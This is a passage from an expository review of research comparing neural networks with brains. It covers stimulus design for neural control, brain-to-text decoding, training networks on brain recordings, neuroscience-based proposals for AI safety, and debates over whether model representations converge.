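The designed images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, which a linear model does not capture. Walker and colleagues chose neurons that responded reliably and whose responses both models predicted fairly well, so the success rates do not apply to V1 neurons in general. The last three comparisons also come from one mouse.

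Researchers have since used the method to study *invariance*, the changes to an image that leave a neuron's response the same. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* applied it to mouse V1. The paper also used a large model of mouse cortex to analyse neurons whose connections were known, which led to a new claim about the circuit. Neurons that received signals tended to be more invariant than the neurons that sent them, and less invariant neurons formed more synapses.

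### Equal prediction, unequal control

The advantage of designing stimuli is clearest when two models have the same prediction score. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, a conference abstract, compared two versions of the network ResNet-50 that predicted IT responses to photographs almost equally well. One was ordinary, and the other had received *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to resist tiny image changes that would otherwise make it give the wrong answer.

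The researchers used each network to create images predicted to raise the response at each recording site in graded steps, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The images from the adversarially trained network reliably changed the neurons' firing as predicted, and controlled it far better than the other network's images did. A likely reason is that gradient ascent on an ordinary network finds fine patterns that affect the network but not the brain. The comparison involves only two networks, but it shows that networks with equal regression scores can differ greatly in how well they control neurons.

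### Choosing sentences for the language network

Gradient ascent is harder to apply to sentences than to images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) mostly searched existing text instead. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences during fMRI. The researchers averaged the response to each sentence across the left-hemisphere language network and fitted an encoding model to predict that average from GPT-2 XL's activations. On sentences left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

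Tuckute and colleagues used the model to rank about 1.8 million sentences. They picked 250 that should produce the strongest responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and 250 that should produce the weakest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". They then scanned new participants, in two different designs. In one, the three kinds of sentence appeared in mixed order, and in the other, sentences of the same kind appeared together in blocks:

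| Design | New participants | "Drive" sentences, relative to ordinary ones | "Suppress" sentences, relative to ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed order | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Blocks | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

The effect went in the same direction in both designs, but its size depended on the design. The predictions also worked for single sentences in the mixed-order experiment, with a correlation of 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences and 0.30 across the 1,000 ordinary ones. The lower figure is a better guide to how well the model distinguishes ordinary sentences.

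Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended largely on a sentence's surprisal and on how well formed it was. Controlling the overall response may therefore require only a model that captures how unusual a sentence is. The experiment did not test whether a model could control the detailed pattern of activity that a particular meaning produces. In a smaller experiment with two people, the researchers used gradients to modify sentences. This raised the response by 57% but failed to lower it, probably because the modified sentences often resembled lists of words, which were not in the data used to fit the model.

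### Stimuli that separate networks from people

All of these experiments use a model to change a brain response. Researchers can also use a model to find stimuli that it represents in the same way and then ask whether people perceive them as the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and others did this for vision and hearing. They started with a natural image or sound x₀ and adjusted noise x until it produced nearly the same activations φ at a chosen layer, by minimising

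‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖²

The result is a *model metamer*. The network still classifies it as it did the original, because every later layer receives almost the same input. But people often could not recognise metamers made from late layers, which tended to look or sound like noise. The network had therefore become invariant to differences that matter to people. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, so many of these invariances are specific to a single network. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, which is consistent with the results on controlling IT. Networks with higher scores on standard brain benchmarks did not tend to produce more recognisable metamers.

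*Controversial stimuli* provide a direct comparison of two models. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte (2020) adjusted images until one model confidently classified them as, for example, a 3 and another confidently classified them as a 7. People then judged what the images showed. This is an efficient way to choose between models that agree on natural images, because at least one model must be wrong about each adjusted image. For handwritten digits and small photographs, the models that best predicted people's judgements had learned something about the distribution of the images as well as their labels. No model fully explained the human responses.

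#### Changing the size of an object

A more specific test uses people's ability to recognise a new object at a very different size after seeing it once. In *Beyond neural predictivity*, Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with an updated version of HMAX, an older model of the ventral stream. HMAX is designed to tolerate changes in size. It analyses an image at several sizes and repeatedly pools the results from neighbouring sizes. The two kinds of network recognised objects about equally well and had similar Brain-Score results for IT under the usual procedure.

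Rodríguez and colleagues then fitted the mapping from network to IT on objects of one size and tested it on other sizes. Suppose an IT neuron responds to both small and large faces, but a network has a separate unit for each. A regression fitted on small faces gives weight only to the small-face unit, so its prediction fails for large faces. The ordinary networks' scores fell substantially, while HMAX's held up. Unlike the ordinary networks, HMAX also matched people at discriminating unfamiliar Korean characters across sizes.

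In V4, some neurons keep their preference for a particular curvature when a shape changes size. Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much the preferences of network units changed, with 0 meaning no change, and tested whether the distribution of these changes differed from published V4 data:

| Model | Typical change in preference with size | Difference from V4 |
|---|---|---|
| HMAX | 0.080 | not significant (p = 0.21) |
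| AlexNet | 0.609 | significant (p = 0.0004) |
| ResNet-18 | 0.754 | significant (p < 0.001) |
| Vision transformer | 0.156 | significant (p < 0.001) |

HMAX's success is less surprising than the other networks' failure, because HMAX has tolerance to size built in. An extra term in its training also rewarded similar representations at neighbouring sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling. The results are stronger evidence that a network can predict IT well on a standard benchmark without having IT's tolerance to size.

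### Removing parts of a language model

Two studies found that the parts of a language model that matter for language also resemble the brain. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) looked for language units in 18 language models, using the method neuroscientists use to locate the language network in people. Switching off these units made the models much worse at language tasks, whereas switching off random units did not. Their activity also resembled recordings from the human language network more than that of random units did. *Encoding Brain Regions with Sentiment-Relevant Circuits in LLMs* (Sagimbayeva and Dong, 2025) reports that removing components involved in processing sentiment made a model less similar to the brain's language regions.

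Both studies picked components for their role in the model and then examined their similarity to the brain. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, which studied *attention heads*, components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Llama-3.1-70B, the first of their 17 models, has 5,120 heads.

The brain data came from Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and had to choose the eighth, in this case B, while researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. The language models did the same task with words or symbols after seeing three solved examples. Pinier and colleagues used RSA to score how closely each attention head's output resembled the EEG signal from frontal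 electrodes across eight patterns.

They also measured how much each head contributed to the right answer. They gave the model a prompt with a scrambled pattern, replaced one head's output with its average output for intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The heads with the largest effects are called *function-vector heads*. Across all the heads in a model, the correlation between this effect and similarity to the EEG averaged only 0.017.

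The researchers then removed heads in order, starting with those that scored highest on a given measure, by setting their outputs to zero. They compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the largest extra loss, based on averages over the 17 models:

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
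|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Heads that represent the pattern across languages and formats | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Heads most similar to the EEG | 12.8 | 24.5% |

Removing function-vector heads did the most damage, as expected, because the researchers had selected them for their effect on the answer. The comparison between EEG-similar heads and random heads is more informative. Removing the EEG-similar heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so similarity to the EEG gives some indication, though a weak one, of what the model relies on.

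Noise may explain part of the weakness. The EEG comparison uses only 28 pairs of patterns, averaged over a group of people, and the signal reflects how people inspect the icons as well as how they reason. Other heads may also compensate when one is missing, which would hide its contribution. The brain-like heads might prove more important with a different recording method or task.

Many of the attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B that were most similar to the EEG attended to the symbol that appeared only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, the heads that attended most to this symbol also matched where people looked, with an average correlation of 0.37. Yet removing such heads did less damage on average than removing random ones. In five of the eight patterns, this symbol is also the correct answer, and most of the match with human gaze came from these five. People may look at the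 symbol because it is unusual or because they need it for the answer, but the models can attend to it without using it.

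## Decoding brain recordings and training networks on them

An encoding model uses a network's features to predict a brain's response. *Decoding* does the reverse, using a recording to infer what the person saw, heard or typed. Network features help with this because other programs can already turn them into text or pictures. Researchers also use brain recordings to train networks, either by adding the recordings to an existing objective or by training a model mainly to reproduce them.

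### How a decoder works

Many decoders have two stages. For example, a researcher scans a person looking at thousands of photographs and computes each photograph's features in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The researcher then fits a mapping from the brain responses to these features. When the person sees a new photograph, the mapping estimates its CLIP features from the scan alone, and a generator network turns the estimate into an image. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) applies the same scheme to text. Its decoder maps the MEG response to a whole sentence into a space of sentence meanings and converts the result back into words, so it doesn't require the timing of each word.

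The generator has learned from its own training data what pictures or sentences usually look like. It uses this knowledge, called its *prior*, to fill in whatever the recording leaves out. If the recording indicates only a furry animal on grass, the generator may still produce a sharp image of a dog wearing a collar.

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, keep the two contributions apart in their formula. Their decoder gives a candidate sentence y, made up of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, the score

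S(y) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(wᵢ) + λ log p(y)

Here Aᵢ(wᵢ) measures how well the brain response at position i fits the word wᵢ, p(y) is the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence, and λ sets the language model's influence. Suppose the response to the word after "I want some" fits "water" and "doctor" equally well, and fits both better than any other word. The decoder chooses "water" because the language model gives it a much higher probability.

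To find out how much the recording contributes, researchers can run the same decoder on noise or on recordings that belong to other words. Jayalath and Parker Jones did this with 100 short sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for water. They assembled each sentence from MEG responses to separately recorded words, all from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech. The *word error rate* is the number of words that the decoder replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct sentence:

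| Input to the decoder | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Noise and language model | 97.1% |
| MEG responses to the wrong words, and language model | 88.3% |
| Correct MEG responses alone | 74.3% |
| Correct MEG responses and language model | 36.6% |

When given noise, the decoder does worse than the language model alone because it treats the noise as evidence and moves away from likely sentences. The correct recordings alone and the language model alone give about the same error, and combining them halves it, so the recordings do contribute to the result.

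The conditions were favourable, however. The decoder chose from only 92 words, was given the number of words and when each one began, and combined five responses to each word. With one response per word, the error rate was 65.6%. The language model was also given a description of the patient's situation, and replacing it with a general description raised the error rate from 36.6% to 55.2%.

### Shortcuts that need no brain activity

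A decoder can also gain accuracy from the way researchers prepare the recordings. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) cut out a three-second piece of the recording beginning at the start of each word and gave a network all the pieces from a sentence together. They attributed much of the network's accuracy to its use of the surrounding sentence.

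But most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring pieces overlap. If one word begins 0.3 seconds after another, the second piece mostly repeats the first, shifted by 0.3 seconds. The network can use this shift to estimate how long the first word lasted, which helps it tell "the" from a longer word.

Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this by replacing the MEG recording with an artificial signal unrelated to the speech. The network had to identify the 50 most frequent words, so guessing would succeed 2% of the time:

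| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, whole sentence together | 22.0% |
| Intervals between words only | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, each word separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal without overlap | 5.8% |

Almost all the benefit of processing a sentence's words together could thus come from timing. Word rate caused a similar problem for encoding models of language. The timing shortcut also made the decoder's output less useful. Results with patient sentences were good only after Jayalath and Parker Jones made the network process each word separately.

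Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, found another shortcut. A decoder given inputs of different lengths still reached 66.3% accuracy when Gaussian noise replaced the MEG recordings, because the length of the input partly revealed the answer. Accuracy on noise fell almost to chance once every input had the same length and no piece of speech appeared in both the training and the test data.

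The decoder still worked on real MEG recordings under these controls. Given a three-second recording, it picked the matching audio out of 1,464 candidates 44% of the time in one data set. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prefer this kind of matching test to text generation because the chance level is known and no language model can make a poor result look fluent.

### Stories and pictures from fMRI

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and others decoded continuous stories from fMRI recordings. They scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of stories, and fitted an encoding model to each person's responses (The Decoder, *AI system reconstructs words from brain data*). When they decoded a new story, a language model proposed several continuations of the text, and the encoding model predicted the brain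 response to each. The decoder kept the continuations whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

The decoder's word error rate was 92–94%, only slightly better than the roughly 96% for text that the language model produced without a scan. Word error is a poor measure of this decoder because fMRI is too slow to separate individual words. Matuschak points out in his reading notes on the preprint that the output captures the gist rather than the wording. For example, when a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's license yet, the decoder produced a sentence about someone who had not started to learn to drive. The output also scored above chance on measures of meaning for most of the story, so the scan supplied information about the content.

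The decoder needed the person's cooperation. A decoder trained on other people's scans performed barely above chance, and participants could disrupt decoders trained on their own scans by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025, Tang and Huth reduced the data needed from a new person to about an hour of scanning by adapting a decoder trained on other people. The new person could watch silent films during the scan instead of listening to stories. The method still requires them to lie motionless and pay attention.

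Image decoders also now need less data from each new person. MindEye2, which Paul Scotti and others presented in 2024, uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which some participants spent up to 40 hours in the scanner. It learns from seven people, then adapts to an eighth. It maps the new person's scan into a space shared by all participants and then into CLIP features, from which a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion produces the picture. Picking the correct photograph out of 300 using these features tests the mapping without the generator. MindEye2 did this 98.8% of the time with 40 hours of data from the new person and 79.0% with one hour, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

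The recordings clearly distinguish these photographs from each other, but this does not mean that a decoder can reconstruct whatever a person sees. Ken Shirakawa, Yukiyasu Kamitani and others argued in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) that the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset fall into a limited number of groups, and that the training and test sets contain the same groups. A decoder can then identify the group, and the generator can produce a typical picture from it. The methods they examined did much worse on a data set designed to avoid this overlap. A fair test of reconstruction should therefore use kinds of picture that are absent from the training data.

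A related method produces descriptions instead of pictures. *Mind captioning* (2025) decodes a language model's features from fMRI recordings of a person watching a video, then repeatedly changes the words of a candidate description until its features match the decoded ones. It also works to some extent when people only recall a video. The method can describe videos without activity from the language network, which fits Conwell and colleagues' finding that language models predict activity in visual cortex even in monkeys.

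### Typed sentences from MEG

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes what a person types, whereas the decoders described so far recover something a person perceived or imagined. It can therefore use signals from brain areas that control the fingers. For *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy, Zhang and colleagues recorded 35 healthy volunteers, some with EEG, some with MEG and five with both. Each person memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them without seeing the letters, for about 0.9 hours per recording method.

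The decoder has three stages. A convolutional network processes half a second of the recording around each keystroke, a transformer combines the keystrokes of a sentence, and a simple language model corrects the result using common sequences of letters. For one sentence, the convolutional network produced "LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS", the transformer changed this to "LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS", and the language model corrected it to "LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS". The language model sometimes even corrected the person's own typing errors.

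On average, Brain2Qwerty got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. The best person's error rate was 19%. A later journal version gives averages of 29% and 65%. The decoder tended to confuse keys that are close together on the keyboard, so it relied mainly on finger movements. It also needed the time of each keypress, so it might have used the same shortcut as the word decoder. Jayalath and Parker Jones ran their artificial-signal test on it and found that timing explained little of its performance.

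The second version, by Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, no longer needs the keystroke times. Nine people typed 22,000 English sentences in all, with ten hours of MEG from each person. One network converts the signal into characters, a second groups the characters' features into words, and a fine-tuned language model, Qwen3, produces the final sentence. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives the results with and without a language model:

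| Version of the decoder | Words wrong | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without a separate language model | 55% | 28% |
| With a simple model of letter sequences | 43% | 26% |
| With Qwen3 | 39% | 31% |

The first row shows that most of the characters came from the recording, although the first network may also have learned common letter sequences during training. Qwen3 got more words right but more characters wrong, because it produces a fluent sentence even when the signal is weak. For the person with the worst results, it turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs". A user might miss such an error more easily than a string of misspelt words.

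The lowest word error rate for any participant was 22%. Each doubling of the data improved accuracy by roughly the same amount, and the improvement had not levelled off at 90 hours. According to *Text Without Typing*, an article from deeplearning.ai, training on recordings from all nine participants gave a median word error rate of 47.8%, compared with 66.5% for training on one participant.

Implants are still much more accurate, with word error rates below 2% for typing. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) decoded the attempted finger movements of two people with paralysis after as few as 30 calibration sentences, in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*. Brain2Qwerty has been tested only on healthy people who physically typed, and The Next Web objects in *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) that its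 intended users cannot type. Meta says in *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) that the system can decode in real time, but The Decoder reports that it does not yet do so.

These results are impressive as engineering, but they provide little evidence about whether language models resemble the brain. Qwen3 helps because it can estimate which sentences are likely, and it would help in much the same way if the signal came from a faulty keyboard.

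### Adding brain data to the objective

A decoder leaves the network that supplies its features as it is. Researchers can instead change a network so that its representations become more like those in a brain. They add a term to its objective:

L = L_task + α L_brain

L_task is the network's usual error on its task, such as labelling photographs. L_brain measures how far the network's representations are from the brain's, and α sets the weight given to L_brain.

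In *Learning from brains how to regularize machines* (2019), Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and others based the second term on similarities between pairs of images, much as in RSA:

L_brain = Σᵢⱼ (Sᵢⱼ(network) − Sᵢⱼ(brain))²

Here Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the responses to images i and j. If the similarity for two images is 0.8 in mouse visual cortex and 0.3 in the network, the pair adds 0.25 to the sum. Training then makes the network's responses to the two images more alike. Networks trained this way performed better on noisy images and on *adversarial images*, which are altered to fool a network.

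Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar and others did something similar with IT recordings from six macaques in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2023), using CKA to measure similarity. They trained many versions of a network and compared them with recordings from animals not used in training. The versions more similar to IT made errors more like those of people and better resisted adversarial images. The improvements carried over to images with a different appearance, but not to kinds of object the monkeys had not seen during the recordings. This is a serious limitation, because a network in everyday use will have to process many such objects.

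#### Brain-tuning speech models

Oota, Çelik and colleagues found that speech models predict activity in later language areas only through simple features, such as those of the sound. To try to correct this, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva (2025) continued training several speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, a method they called *brain-tuning*. Afterwards the models predicted new recordings from language areas better, relied less on simple features to do so and performed better on tasks that require some understanding of meaning.

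The improvement in tasks is more interesting than the improvement in predicting fMRI, which is expected from a model trained to do that. The recordings seem to provide information about meaning that the models had not learned from sound alone. A text model might provide the same information more cheaply, so the finding does not show that brain data is the best source.

### Making language models less brain-like

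If similarity to the brain is useful to a language model, removing it should harm the model. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, using BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and of six people reading stories from a radio programme.

They gave each model a second output, which predicts the brain responses from the model's activations, and trained the whole system with the objective

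L = 0.1 L_lm + 10 L_ba

L_lm is the usual error in predicting words. L_ba is the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and actual brain responses, averaged over voxels, so it falls as the predictions improve. Squaring matters because a correlation of −0.9 is as informative as one of 0.9. The second output learns to reduce L_ba, but a *gradient reversal layer* between this output and the rest of the model changes the sign of the training signal. The rest of the model therefore learns to increase L_ba, by making its activations less useful for predicting brain responses.

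The training could damage a model regardless of what information it removes. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained comparison models in the same way after shuffling the order of the fMRI images, so that the images no longer matched the text. They compared a pair of models only if both predicted words about equally well and the one trained on the unshuffled images was significantly worse at predicting brain activity. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the pairs for six of the eight participants met these conditions.

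They then trained simple classifiers on the models' activations for more than 200 language tasks and counted how often one model did significantly better than the other. Overall, the less brain-like models won significantly less often. The results for individual models were less uniform:

| Model | *Harry Potter* recordings | Radio story recordings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | significantly worse | significantly worse |
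| Llama | significantly worse | significantly worse |
| GPT-2 | worse, not significant (p = 0.055) | inconsistent |

The losses appeared largest in meaning and grammar, but the difference was not significant in any single area of language when averaged over all models and recordings. The researchers also trained models to be more brain-like. These consistently beat the comparison models, but the original models, without this training, still did better in some settings.

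The evidence supports the claim that some of the information that predicts brain responses is also useful for language tasks. This is weaker than Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that a model must be similar to the brain to keep its competence in language. Brain responses to a story depend strongly on the meanings of its words, so a model that loses the ability to predict them probably loses some information about meaning. The shuffled recordings are an incomplete control because the model's activations could predict almost nothing in them, which left less for the training to remove. A stronger control would remove an equal amount of other information from the activations. The count of wins also doesn't measure the size of the losses, since a small difference can be statistically significant.

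### Models trained mainly on recordings

With enough data, researchers can train a large model mainly to predict brain activity. Walker and colleagues did this on a small scale when they designed images for mouse V1. In 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and others described a much larger version in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. The work was part of MICrONS, a project that recorded activity in mouse visual cortex and reconstructed the wiring of the same tissue. The recordings covered about 135,000 neurons in mice watching videos.

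The model has a large core that all the mice share and smaller parts specific to each mouse. Wang and colleagues trained the core on one group of mice. For a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the specific parts, which required far less data than training a whole model. The model learned only from natural videos, but it also predicted responses to artificial stimuli such as noise and patterns of coherent motion. What it learned about each neuron's responses also helped predict the neuron's anatomical type and connections, although it was not trained on the wiring.

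Predicting responses to noise is a harder test than predicting responses to new natural videos, because noise lacks many regularities of natural scenes. But all the tests were within mouse visual cortex, so they do not show that the model would work for another species or for an animal making decisions about what it sees.

TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026, predicts fMRI responses across the whole human cortex. It learns to do this by combining video, sound and text features from pretrained networks. Meta trained it on over 1,000 hours of recordings and reports that it can predict responses to new stimuli, in new tasks and in people who were not in the training data. Researchers can use such a model to try out an experiment without a scanner, but its predictions are limited by the spatial and temporal resolution of fMRI. Accurate predictions also don't establish that the model explains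 how the brain works.

### Could brain data make AI systems safer?

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues propose using neuroscience to make AI systems safer. People can usually cope well with unfamiliar situations, understand ambiguous requests and cooperate. If these abilities depend on how the brain represents and processes information, copying the relevant parts might give AI systems the same abilities.

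Mineault and colleagues evaluate seven approaches and describe many of the proposals as still at an early stage. One is to build accurate models of the sensory systems, find out what makes them robust and use the same features in AI. Another is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data so that they generalise more like people. A third is to infer what the brain's own objectives are. Others include simulating whole brains in detail and using neuroscience methods to examine what happens inside a network.

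One objection is that copying a whole human mind would also copy what makes people unsafe. Mineault and colleagues accept that people wage war, favour their own groups and can be manipulated, so they recommend reproducing only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other people's intentions. Researchers must therefore know which features of brain activity produce the desired property. Most of the training methods described above do not select features this way, since they reward a match with whatever the recordings contain.

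The results so far address only a small part of the proposal. Training on brain recordings made Dapello and colleagues' networks more robust to adversarial images, but only for the kinds of object in the recordings. Similar training barely raised the brain score of Gokce and colleagues' vision transformer and made it slightly less accurate at recognising objects. Brain-tuned speech and language models improved at some language tasks, which makes them more capable but not necessarily safer. Mineault and colleagues themselves prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. None of these experiments tested whether training on brain data makes a system more cooperative or better at following a person's intentions.

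## Do models and brains converge on the same representations?

Researchers who train networks on brain recordings assume that ordinary training leaves something out. A popular hypothesis holds that all capable systems arrive at the same representations. If so, future models of any design should resemble brains, and the gap should shrink without training on brain recordings.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

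*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same dog. A vision model and a language model that had both learned enough about the world would then represent the dog in the same way.

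Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer for a model to learn. Second, larger models are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues suggest this tendency grows with size, which would stop large models from using their extra capacity in different ways.

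They also show how convergence could happen in a simplified world. A contrastive network learns which observations tend to occur close together. The similarity it should give to two observations a and b is, up to a constant, their *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose a dog and a lead each appear in 10% of scenes. By chance, they would appear together in 1% of scenes, so if they appear together in 5%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 5. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share a picture or a caption, then the dog and the lead appear together equally often in pictures and in captions. A vision network and a language network would therefore learn the same similarities.

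Real data do not meet this condition. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and it is hard to draw a picture of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that models cannot fully agree if their data contain different information.

Simple networks can also fail to converge when their data are identical. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained linear networks to reconstruct their input. Pairs of networks with different starting weights never agreed on the distances between inputs, however much data they received, unless training penalized large weights. With that penalty, they agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 training examples. This fits the idea that a preference for simple solutions produces convergence, but it shows that more data alone may not be enough.

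Shi and colleagues calculated the best solutions for two different contrastive objectives in a small artificial world. With about 17 billion examples, the two solutions ranked the distances between eight inputs in the same order in 94 of 96 comparisons, but the distances themselves still differed. Networks with different objectives may therefore rank pairs of inputs by similarity in the same order while differing in how similar each pair is.

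### Counting shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each of 1,024 pairs of picture and caption, they listed the ten most similar other pairs according to each model. The *mutual nearest-neighbour* score is the average share of the two lists that match:

s = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

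Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two models' lists for item i, k is the length of each list and n is the number of items. Each list contains 10 of the 1,023 other items, so two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours.

Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

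#### Correcting for the size of the models

Other evidence for convergence came from measures such as CKA, which compare the similarities between all the items rather than just the nearest ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that these scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Unrelated representations have a CKA above zero, and it grows with the number of units relative to the number of items. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models' best score will tend to be higher by chance.

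To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the captions no longer belonged to the pictures. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the choice of layers, and found a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If a score s is above the threshold, its calibrated value is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the large model's advantage disappears.

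Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them. They named this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. The correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so the global trend weakened substantially but did not disappear.

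The correction may itself remove a real trend, according to Shi and colleagues. They show that the average CKA of shuffled data is

√(R_A R_B) / (n − 1)

where R_A and R_B are the effective numbers of directions in which the two representations vary. With 1,024 items, this chance level is about 0.05 if both numbers are 50 and about 0.20 if both are 200. The threshold for the best pair of layers follows the highest chance level anywhere in the two models, even if the layers that match best are different ones. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly CKA rose with size in four families of language models, where 1 means that it always rose and −1 that it always fell:

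| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the trend kept the same direction after calibration in all four model families. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. Two of the families contain only three model sizes, too few to establish a trend.

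Even the nearest-neighbour trend depends on how researchers prepare the activations, a detail that should not affect a claim about all capable models. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend with size reversed from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports global convergence in a weaker sense. It compared the trees that connect all the items with the shortest total distance. Models increasingly agreed on which items were directly connected, but much less on the lengths of those connections. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the connections shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this mostly repeats the local result.

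### Broad categories and fine distinctions

With only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car may have other vehicles as neighbours in both models because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested larger collections. With millions of items, both models might find good matches but different ones, such as a car photographed from the same angle for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

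The score for ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but it means the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

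Shi and colleagues agree that comparing a fixed number of neighbours tests finer distinctions as a collection grows, and they attribute at least part of the drop to this change of scale. In their own tests, doubling the number of items lowered the score by about a third for pairs of vision and language models, 14% for pairs of vision models and 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random weights. Agreement expected by chance would fall by half. The two groups differ mainly in how they define convergence. Koepke and colleagues require agreement at every scale, because identical representations would show it, and by that standard vision and language models are far from convergence.

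Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. Newer models scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their agreement with vision models levelled off. The trend partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction. Most of this analysis used a single vision model, although larger versions of it gave the same result. Improving both kinds of model together might still increase agreement.

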